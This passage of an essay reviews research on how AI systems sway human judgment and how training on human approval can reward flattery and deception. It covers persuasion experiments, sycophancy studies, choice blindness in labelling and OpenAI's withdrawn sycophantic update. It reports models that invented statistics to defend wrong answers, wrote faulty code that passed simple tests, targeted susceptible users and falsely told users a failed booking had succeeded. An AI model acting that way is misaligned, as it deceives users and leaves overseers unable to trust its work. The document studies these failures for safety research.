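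The size of the effect is uncertain. The analysis includes only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could later say both who had advised them and what the advice was. The researchers planned this exclusion in advance, but people who agreed with the advice may have remembered it better, which would exaggerate its influence. Everyone also received advice, so the experiment can't show how far either answer moved people from what they would have said alone. The survey took about five minutes and didn't test whether the judgments lasted.

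In two studies with 1,925 people, Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's, and not only on moral questions. But it had less effect on decisions rooted in negative emotions, and none when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. People who worried more about making wrong decisions were more easily influenced by both the expert and the AI, while how much people trusted AI made no difference.

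AI can also sway quick judgments that have nothing to do with values. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Over 300 trials, they switched about 33% of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% of the time when it matched. The AI was biased towards one answer, and people who worked with it became more biased themselves. Some data labelling resembles this task, because people make many quick judgments they aren't very sure of.

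### Argument in conversation

The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

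Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the AI's position. Those who initially disagreed with it moved 15.2 points. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was about 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what made some models more persuasive than others:

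| Change | Extra shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| A reward model to pick each reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

The reward model in the second row, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind rather than how much the person would like it. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

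Giving the models information about the user hardly made them more persuasive, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses. The models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, with each additional claim in a conversation associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But the claims also became less reliable. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

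However, when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Models probably make false claims because they run out of good ones when they have to produce a lot.

These models all date from May 2025 or earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts.

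Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to move. In late 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported an experiment in which about 2,300 Americans talked with an AI before the 2024 presidential election. An AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the AI moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, so an AI could probably tell them less that was new.

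Even a 3.9-point shift is large compared with the effect of ordinary campaigning. But Lin and colleagues measured people's preferences in a survey, and a shift there might not have changed how they voted.

In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, more than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker who examined a sample of the AI's claims judged nearly all of them true. The study shows that conversation can have a lasting effect even on strongly held beliefs, at least when the evidence is against them.

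Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is unclear how often people would sit through long, factual political arguments unless they were paid to. This limits how much AI can shift public opinion, but it is less reassuring about the people who oversee AI systems, because companies often pay them to read what those systems write, including their arguments.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it was in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On ordinary requests for advice, the models approved of the user's actions about 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to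 be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

The researchers then tested how this approval affects people. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Some talked to a version that took their side and others to a version that didn't. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or put things right. People whose AI had taken their side rated themselves 1.04 points higher on being right and 0.49 points lower on willingness to make amends than the others did.

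The differences were larger when 804 people imagined being in someone else's conflict and read a single reply from an AI. Those who read the flattering reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and were 1.45 points less willing to make amends. Perhaps people have firmer opinions about conflicts they have lived through. But the two experiments differed in other ways too, which could also explain the larger differences.

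Flattery may account for only part of these differences. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gives the instructions for the live conversations. One version of the AI had to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The gap of 1.04 points could therefore come from one version's approval, the other's disapproval, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people tended to take neutral replies as approval.

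Participants trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. They were also as likely to call it objective or fair as people who had talked to the critical AI were to say the same of theirs. The researchers measured this straight after the conversation, so it isn't known whether people still felt as sure of themselves a week later.

### Telling people that the source is an AI

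If people discount what an AI tells them, labeling text as AI-generated might protect them from being persuaded by it. Several experiments have tested this by giving everyone the same text and changing only what they believed about its source.

Krügel and colleagues told some participants that the trolley advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. The advice had almost the same effect on both groups. In a similar test by Cheng and colleagues, 801 people read flattering or critical replies about an imaginary conflict. People who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower than people who thought a person had, but the flattering reply affected their judgment of the conflict just as much.

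Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments for various policies, which moved their opinions by an average of almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Most people believed the labels saying whether an AI or a human expert had written the arguments, but the labels made no significant difference to how far their opinions moved.

Labels affect which advice people say they prefer. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people who knew which advice came from an AI at first preferred it in 27% of dilemmas. This rose to 47% once they had evidence of its quality, and the figure was 54% when the source was not disclosed. *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who actually wrote them.

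People's attitude to an AI is a poor guide to how much it influences them. An overseer may sincerely say that she doesn't trust AI systems very much and still change her mind because of an AI's argument. The argument gives her something to think about, and she can't easily put it out of her mind just because it came from an AI.

### Reasons and swapped answers

The AI experiments can be roughly compared with the swapped political answers in the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues if all the shifts are on a 100-point scale:

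| Influence | Immediate shift | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped political answers, accepted or not | 12–13 points | 36–60% after a week |
| Slanted writing assistant | about 12 points | Not measured |
| Conversation about a political issue | about 9 points | 36–42% after a month |
| An AI that approves instead of disapproving | about 17 points | Not measured |

The last row shows the gap between two AIs that pushed in opposite directions, so each AI's effect was probably smaller. The topics and participants also varied between rows, so a difference of a few points means little. But the shifts are broadly similar in size, and an AI can produce them without deceiving anyone about what they chose.

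However, opinion shifts of the same size can have different causes. Someone who learns that a policy costs twice as much as she thought may turn against it even if her values are fixed. The AI seems to have persuaded people in the political conversations mostly by supplying claims, as it did in the conversations about conspiracy theories. Both sets of conversations are good evidence that AI can influence people, but weak evidence that people construct their preferences while answering.

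The other experiments are better evidence of construction. ChatGPT's advice about the trolley problem contained no new facts, and its arguments weren't very deep, yet opposite advice led to opposite majorities. In the live conversations about personal conflicts, participants knew far more about what had happened than the AI did, although it could suggest another way to look at the events. Their judgment of their own behaviour still depended on which version of the AI they had talked to. And the writing assistant changed opinions more than a list of its arguments did, which suggests that people were forming part of their opinion as they wrote.

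The writing assistant is also the closest of these to choice blindness, because the AI's words end up in an essay the writer regards as her own. The main difference is that she saw each suggestion and decided whether to accept it. In a choice blindness experiment, the altered answer is already on the form when the participant first sees it.

An AI that rewrites someone's own text comes closer still. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues had Americans who disagreed about gun control discuss it online in pairs. In some pairs, an AI offered one person more polite or understanding versions of the messages they were about to send. People often accepted these versions, and their partners found the conversations better, but views on gun control didn't systematically change. The AI had instructions to change the tone but not the position, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it changed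 both.

### Users who hand over their judgment

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what the AI would try to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead looked at 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

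They looked for three ways a conversation could lead people away from the truth or from their own values: the AI confirming false beliefs, the user leaving moral judgments to the AI, and the user leaving personal decisions to it. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each problem. For example, a user who says she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance is a severe case of leaving moral judgments to it.

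Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, confirming false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer but occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common on personal topics. They made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software.

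In many of the conversations about moral judgments, users asked things like "am I wrong?" and the AI judged them, their partner or a relative. These users rarely argued with the verdict, and because they had asked for it, nobody had to trick them into considering it.

These rates are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one. Errors distort the rates of rare problems even more. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would come to about 0.05% of all conversations. The figures also apply only to Claude, and other assistants may attract different users and respond to them differently.

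Most of the figures also describe possible effects on users, not actual ones. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI wrote for them and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". They knew the AI had written the words, but they felt that the words weren't theirs only after sending them.

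The researchers found no case in which a user had clearly taken on moral judgments that weren't really her own. But their method was very unlikely to detect one, because it relied on users saying so in the same conversation. A user who had sincerely adopted the AI's view of her marriage would see no problem to report.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. Users gave these cases a thumbs up more often than average, even when they seemed to have come away with a false belief, but not when they had acted on the AI's advice and showed signs of regret.

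## What happens when an AI is trained on judgments like these?

Developers can train their next model on users' thumbs-up ratings as well as on labels from paid workers. If people's judgments are easy to change, a model trained on their approval might learn to change them. Whether it does depends on how unstable the labels are and how training handles their weaknesses.

### Choice blindness in labelling work

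Wu tried the choice blindness procedure on preference labelling. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public dataset:

1. The worker read a prompt and two answers side by side, and clicked on the better one.
2. After 0.8 seconds, one answer appeared alone under a heading that said the worker had selected it. In four of the 20 trials, it was the answer the worker had rejected.
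3. The worker wrote down why it was better. (Workers also explained six choices that the software had not swapped.)

Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers never objected. When comparing answers to the question of why people call Lucifer the morning star, one worker chose an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. After the swap, the worker saw an answer that called Lucifer a planet and praised it as "specific and accurate".

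Most of the explanations were less striking than this. Wu sorted them by which answer they described, using AI models to classify them and then checking the results:

| What the worker wrote about | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself (an objection) | 9% |
| The answer the worker had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21% |
| Neither answer in particular | 35.5% |

Workers clearly adopted the wrong answer in about a fifth of the trials. More often they described the answer they had chosen, like the people in the pension experiment who kept describing their original fund. Nine workers who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

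### How many wrong labels does it take?

In a separate experiment, Wu measured how wrong labels affect reward models. He took 160,800 labelled pairs of answers, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a randomly chosen share of them, and trained two reward models on the altered set, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. He then tested the models on other pairs with unaltered labels. He measured accuracy, which is how often a model scored the preferred answer higher, and margin, which is how much higher it scored that answer on average.

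The smaller model's margin fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's when 33% were. Accuracy changed little, falling in the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels wrong and by 4.5 points with 30%.

A short calculation shows why the two measures come apart. Suppose a share p of labellers prefer answer A, and someone then reverses a random share s of the labels:

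share of labels for A = (1 − s) × p + s × (1 − p)

If p is 80% and s is 16%, A still gets 70% of the labels, but its lead under the Bradley–Terry formula shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.87. With 30% of labels reversed, A gets 62% and leads by 0.49. A stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed, so a test that only measures which answer is ahead will barely detect the errors.

A halved margin doesn't necessarily affect a developer who picks the highest-scoring answer. If every lead shrank by the same proportion, the reward model would still rank the answers in the same order. In practice, the leads shrink unevenly. With 10% of labels wrong, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, and with 30% wrong it ranked 20% differently.

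Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and graded their picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, as one would expect from labels that carry no information. But the reward model trained on those labels still gave its own picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so to a developer who watched only those scores, the picks would have appeared to improve steadily.

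Wrong labels on close calls did more damage than wrong labels on clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model changed its ranking of 40% of the test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed 23%. This is worrying because people also miss more swaps when their preferences are weak. But Wu reversed all of the close calls, whereas labellers who are merely unsure would get some of them right.

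### Does failing to object corrupt the data?

Labelling platforms collect only the label, so Wu argues that the swap corrupts the training signal equally whether or not the workers who stayed silent noticed it.

But in his experiment the software recorded each choice before it swapped the answers, so the label was the worker's own whether she noticed the swap, forgot her choice or praised the answer she hadn't chosen. The 91% is therefore not a rate of wrong labels, and it can't be compared with the 16% and 33% that halved the margin.

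A missed swap leaves a wrong label only if the record was already wrong, as in the earlier example of faulty labelling software. If the software records the wrong answer in a share e of cases and workers miss 91% of these errors, the share of wrong labels is 0.91 × e. To reach 16%, the software would have to be wrong about 18% of the time. Faults on this scale do happen. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, where correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. But ordinary labelling usually ends when the worker clicks an answer, and professional software often keeps both answers on the screen, where a swap would be easier to see.

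A swap could do harm in two other ways. A company might train on the written explanations, and the one-fifth of them that described the wrong answer would be bad data. Or a worker who accepts a swap might judge later answers differently, as people did with faces and political statements. Wu didn't test this, and it would matter a great deal here whether workers who said nothing had noticed the swap.

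A less dramatic figure from the same experiment is better evidence that the labels are unreliable. The workers' choices matched the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, while guessing would have matched 50%. The people who built the dataset had reported that researchers and labellers agreed 63% of the time.

Replacing the workers with AI judges would bring different problems. Wu had 15 models choose between answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some seemed to rely on rereading their own reasons to notice the error. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false claims when its reasons were in the conversation and 52% when it had given only a label. Open pressure worked on nearly all the models. When Wu stated a model's choice correctly but said the other answer was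 much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time. These models mostly date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

### How steady are ordinary labels?

Preference labels can change with the method used to collect them, even when nobody deceives the raters. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate AI answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and also compare them in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The two methods gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons. Like the casino gamblers, people ranked the same options differently depending on the method. The figure overstates outright reversals, though, because it includes cases where one method gave a tie and the other didn't. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, so ties must have been common.

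Which AI system looked better also depended on whether people compared answers or rated them. Bansal and colleagues built one system that selected answers using ratings and another that used comparisons. When people judged by comparison, the comparison-based system led the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-based one by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the comparison-based system led by 4 points and the ratings-based one by 5.

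Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two existing datasets for people who had judged the same thing more than once. One person gave an AI's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 of these to the person having no real opinion, as with the greeting, and 14 to constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a person was shown a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and scored it 87 one time and 54 another. Such a reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on how you look at it.

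In the second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. When the same person rated two requests that the researchers judged equivalent, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar one. The comparison used only three pairs of requests, and people could reasonably dispute whether the requests in each pair were equivalent. For example, the first reactor request mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximising power output.

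More labels would average out such inconsistencies if they were random. Ghafouri and colleagues think they aren't, because the less consistent half of the raters also rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this could come from how people use the scale. Someone who marks nearly everything as extremely harmful can't give very different scores to two similar requests, so she will look consistent whatever she thinks.

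*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly that a designer can choose which way people's labels shift. People learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle lost a point for each move and gained 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short routes. One route might have collected more points so far, while the other showed better decisions and was closer to the goal. Some people saw the points each route had earned, others saw how far each fell short of the best possible play, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use these numbers, but their preferences shifted towards the measure they saw.

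Training people to use one of the measures also worked, at least in the same game. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not in others. The scoring rules stayed the same, so the researchers changed how people applied a goal, not the goal itself. The task was also very unlike reading AI answers. Lambert describes the design of screens for labelling AI answers as more of an art than a science, because there is little research on the effect of small changes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels also drift with the labeller's state during a session.

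Some variation in labels comes from differences between labellers rather than from unstable judgment. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), labellers often disagree about how long an answer should be, how it should be laid out, and when an AI should refuse a request, though each labeller may have a steady view.

### Why training would favour flattery

Suppose labellers approve of an AI system's ordinary answers 60% of the time. If the system does better work, approval rises to 65%. If it does the ordinary work but presents it in a flattering way, approval rises to 70%. A developer who trains the system to get approval will get more flattery than good work.

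The standard formula for this kind of training shows how strong the effect can be. In theory, training changes how often the system gives each kind of answer as follows:

new share ∝ old share × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of training, and the shares have to add up to 100%. If the system starts by using each style a third of the time and the reward is the approval rate, the results are:

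| Style | Approval | Share at β = 20 | Share at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 9% | less than 0.1% |
| Better work | 65% | 24% | 0.7% |
| Flattering presentation | 70% | 67% | 99.3% |

A five-point difference in approval is enough for training to favour flattery, even if the system intends nothing and doesn't know what flattery is. Stronger training magnifies the effect. If labellers saw through the flattery and approved of it only 62% of the time, the same formula would favour better work. A system that could combine better work with flattery might do best, so the danger is greatest where the presentation is much easier to improve than the work.

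Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition under which training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Under weak training, this happens exactly when the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough, even if correcting answers score higher on average.

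They then checked how often this happens, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on about 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions but less common on the rest, which were the majority. Training on human preferences therefore doesn't always produce flattery.

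The bias could come from labellers who like a supportive tone, or from labellers who share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is right. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, though they haven't tested this. To correct the bias, they propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers that training doesn't change how often the model gives them. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a user only hints at what she believes.

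### Models that learned to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people. They trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators judged the models' answers and programs from before and after this training. The evaluators had three minutes for each question, with a passage of several thousand words to consult, and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

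| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 30% | 48% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models became better at defending wrong answers by inventing statistics, quoting selectively and arguing more consistently. They also wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied on simple tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so laziness doesn't explain why they missed the faults.

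When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models did become more correct, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem came from the reward rather than from training itself. The time limits probably made the problem worse, because three minutes is too short to check a long passage properly. But paid labellers often work under similar time pressure.

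In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up ratings from users played by other AI models. Some of these simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

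Attempts to prevent this worked only partly. In one task, a chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When another AI model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of their trips instead. The trained models often showed no problems on standard tests for sycophancy. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models scored about the same as before training.

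The researchers' instructions shaped how the simulated users answered, so the study can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. It shows that a model can learn during training to target a small group of susceptible users if there is one. Paid labellers are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can learn to exploit only weaknesses that many labellers share, unless the labellers also talk to it themselves.

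### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The company said the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

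OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version, though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive response from users in the trial.

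The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

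This episode is the best evidence that the problem can reach a widely used product. Several things changed at once, so it isn't a controlled experiment, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. People also corrected the problem, but the flattery was blatant enough for users and staff to notice in a weekend. They might not have noticed a milder version so quickly.

### What newer models and methods show

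The models that Wen and Williams trained in 2024 were small even then, and developers now have more ways to train against sycophancy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy in the narrow sense of giving in to a user's false belief. The agents read the research literature, proposed methods, tried them on a small model and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours.

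The agents' best methods reduced all ten behaviours, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on larger models. For sycophancy, nearly every method trained the model on those of its own answers that didn't give in to the user. In two individual runs, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model's scores and perfect scores, so much of the sycophancy remained.

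Chen and colleagues also tried this on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

So developers can at least partly fix sycophancy without labellers who are immune to flattery, but they need a way to measure it. The tests for sycophancy work because the researchers know the user's belief is false. They have no known correct answer to check against when a user asks whether she treated her sister fairly, or when an overseer has to decide which of two research plans is more promising. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

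Progress in one setting may not carry over to another either. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are more sycophantic when they run inside software that has them work as agents. A model may treat a request to reconsider as evidence that its first answer was wrong. An overseer who questions a correct answer could then get a wrong one, and the change would look just like a model accepting a correction.

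Training on tasks with checkable solutions can also help, as it did when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness. Flattery doesn't affect whether a program passes a test. But the test has to be good, because the model in the programming experiment learned to pass the two simple tests with faulty programs.

### Errors, momentary responses and endorsement

A model that gains approval without doing better work may be exploiting a judge's errors, temporarily changing her response, or changing what she endorses. Each possibility requires different evidence.

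The evidence that training can exploit errors is strong. Wen and colleagues' evaluators wanted to find the right answer and had a financial incentive to do so, but the trained models led them to accept wrong answers more often. The evaluators' standards hadn't changed, and they would presumably have withdrawn their approval of a program if someone had shown them the bug in it.

There is also reasonable evidence that training can take advantage of momentary responses. The people who tried OpenAI's update liked it, and their ratings probably helped make it more flattering. The company still treated flattery as a fault, despite the users' approval. The delivery game shows that a display can change people's labels while their goal stays the same, although the researchers chose that display and no AI learned to use it.

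None of these studies shows that training on approval changes what judges endorse. None tested whether people would stand by their verdicts later or whether their standards had changed. The closest evidence is Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiment, which showed that a reward model can make an AI more persuasive and that part of an AI's effect on opinions can last a month. But persuasion was the goal there, and the people being persuaded weren't overseeing the AI.

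Current training methods also do little to reward a model for changing a judge's standards. Suppose an answer loses the model two points of approval now but makes the same judge rate each of its next ten answers one point higher, for a net gain of eight points. Training that scores each answer separately counts only the two-point loss, so it discourages the answer. Training would favour the answer only if the same judge kept rating the model and the first answer received credit for the later ratings. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour than training over one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer tasks improve.

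A lasting change could still happen as a side effect. If labellers approve of well-argued answers, training will produce more persuasive ones, and someone who reads hundreds of them may adopt the outlook they express. To test this, researchers could have one group of labellers work for several weeks with answers from a model trained on approval, and another group with answers from a model trained on correctness. Both groups would judge the same set of answers at the start and again a month after finishing, then say which of their changed verdicts they stood by.

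## If preferences are constructed, what separates reshaping a judgment from informing it?

If labellers changed their verdicts after weeks of reading an AI system's answers, and stood by the new ones a month later, we still wouldn't know whether the AI had informed or manipulated them. The obvious test is to compare their new verdicts with the ones they would have reached without distortion, but those may not exist if people construct some of their preferences while answering.

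### The missing baseline

In one experiment, some students received a coffee mug and said what prices they would accept to sell it back, while others chose between a mug and the same sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out that being told you already own a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much. But that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

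They find the same difficulty in a study of workers who chose a free snack for the following week. The workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The time of day is a bad reason for choosing a snack, but it doesn't make either snack the wrong choice. Asking which option makes people happier doesn't avoid the problem, because people's ratings of their happiness also depend on what they're thinking about at the time.

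Some choices do have a baseline. If two companies sell the same electricity, someone who picks the more expensive one because the price list confused her has made a mistake. An overseer who approves a program without spotting a bug has made a similar one. But there is no baseline when she has to decide, for example, whether a summary is fair, and her answer depends on how someone asks the question.

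### The cafeteria director

One response is to accept that every presentation influences people and to pick a helpful one. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine the director of a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers as well off as possible, arrange it at random, try to make them obese, or give them what they would choose on their own. But if the order largely determines what people choose, there may be nothing they would choose on their own. In such cases, Sunstein and Thaler write, "true 'preferences' do not formally exist". They conclude that the director should try to help her customers while leaving them free to take anything on offer.

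This is a good reply to anyone who wants an AI to present options without influencing people at all, but it doesn't show that deliberate influence is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, answers it with an example: a man on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door and make the rival late for his interview. The entry cites a 2025 article by Massimo Renzo for a similar argument.

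Random order has an advantage when people don't trust whoever arranges the options, though Sunstein and Thaler assume that nobody would want a cafeteria's food arranged that way. The order still influences each customer, but nobody chooses the direction of that influence. A company that collects preference labels can do the same by randomly deciding which of two answers appears on the left.

It's also unclear what counts as helpful. Sunstein and Thaler judge this by the decisions people would make with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. They compare ordinary choosers to a chess novice, who would do better against an experienced player with a few hints. In chess, everyone agrees on what winning is, so it's easy to tell whether a hint helped. Sunstein and Thaler acknowledge that evidence alone won't settle questions such as whether people do well to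 marry young.

### Is there a rational person inside?

Infante and colleagues think this appeal to perfect reasoning brings back the stored preferences that the cafeteria example was supposed to do without. They call the approach preference purification because it is meant to remove people's mistakes and recover what they would have preferred without them. In their view, it models a human being as an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell.

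They test the idea with a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent, and an improved version of him called SuperReasoner:

1. SuperReasoner has complete information, perfect reasoning and perfect self-control, but otherwise has the same feelings as Joe.
2. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake.
3. Suppose these facts don't settle which is better for him. There is no obvious formula for weighing health against pleasure.
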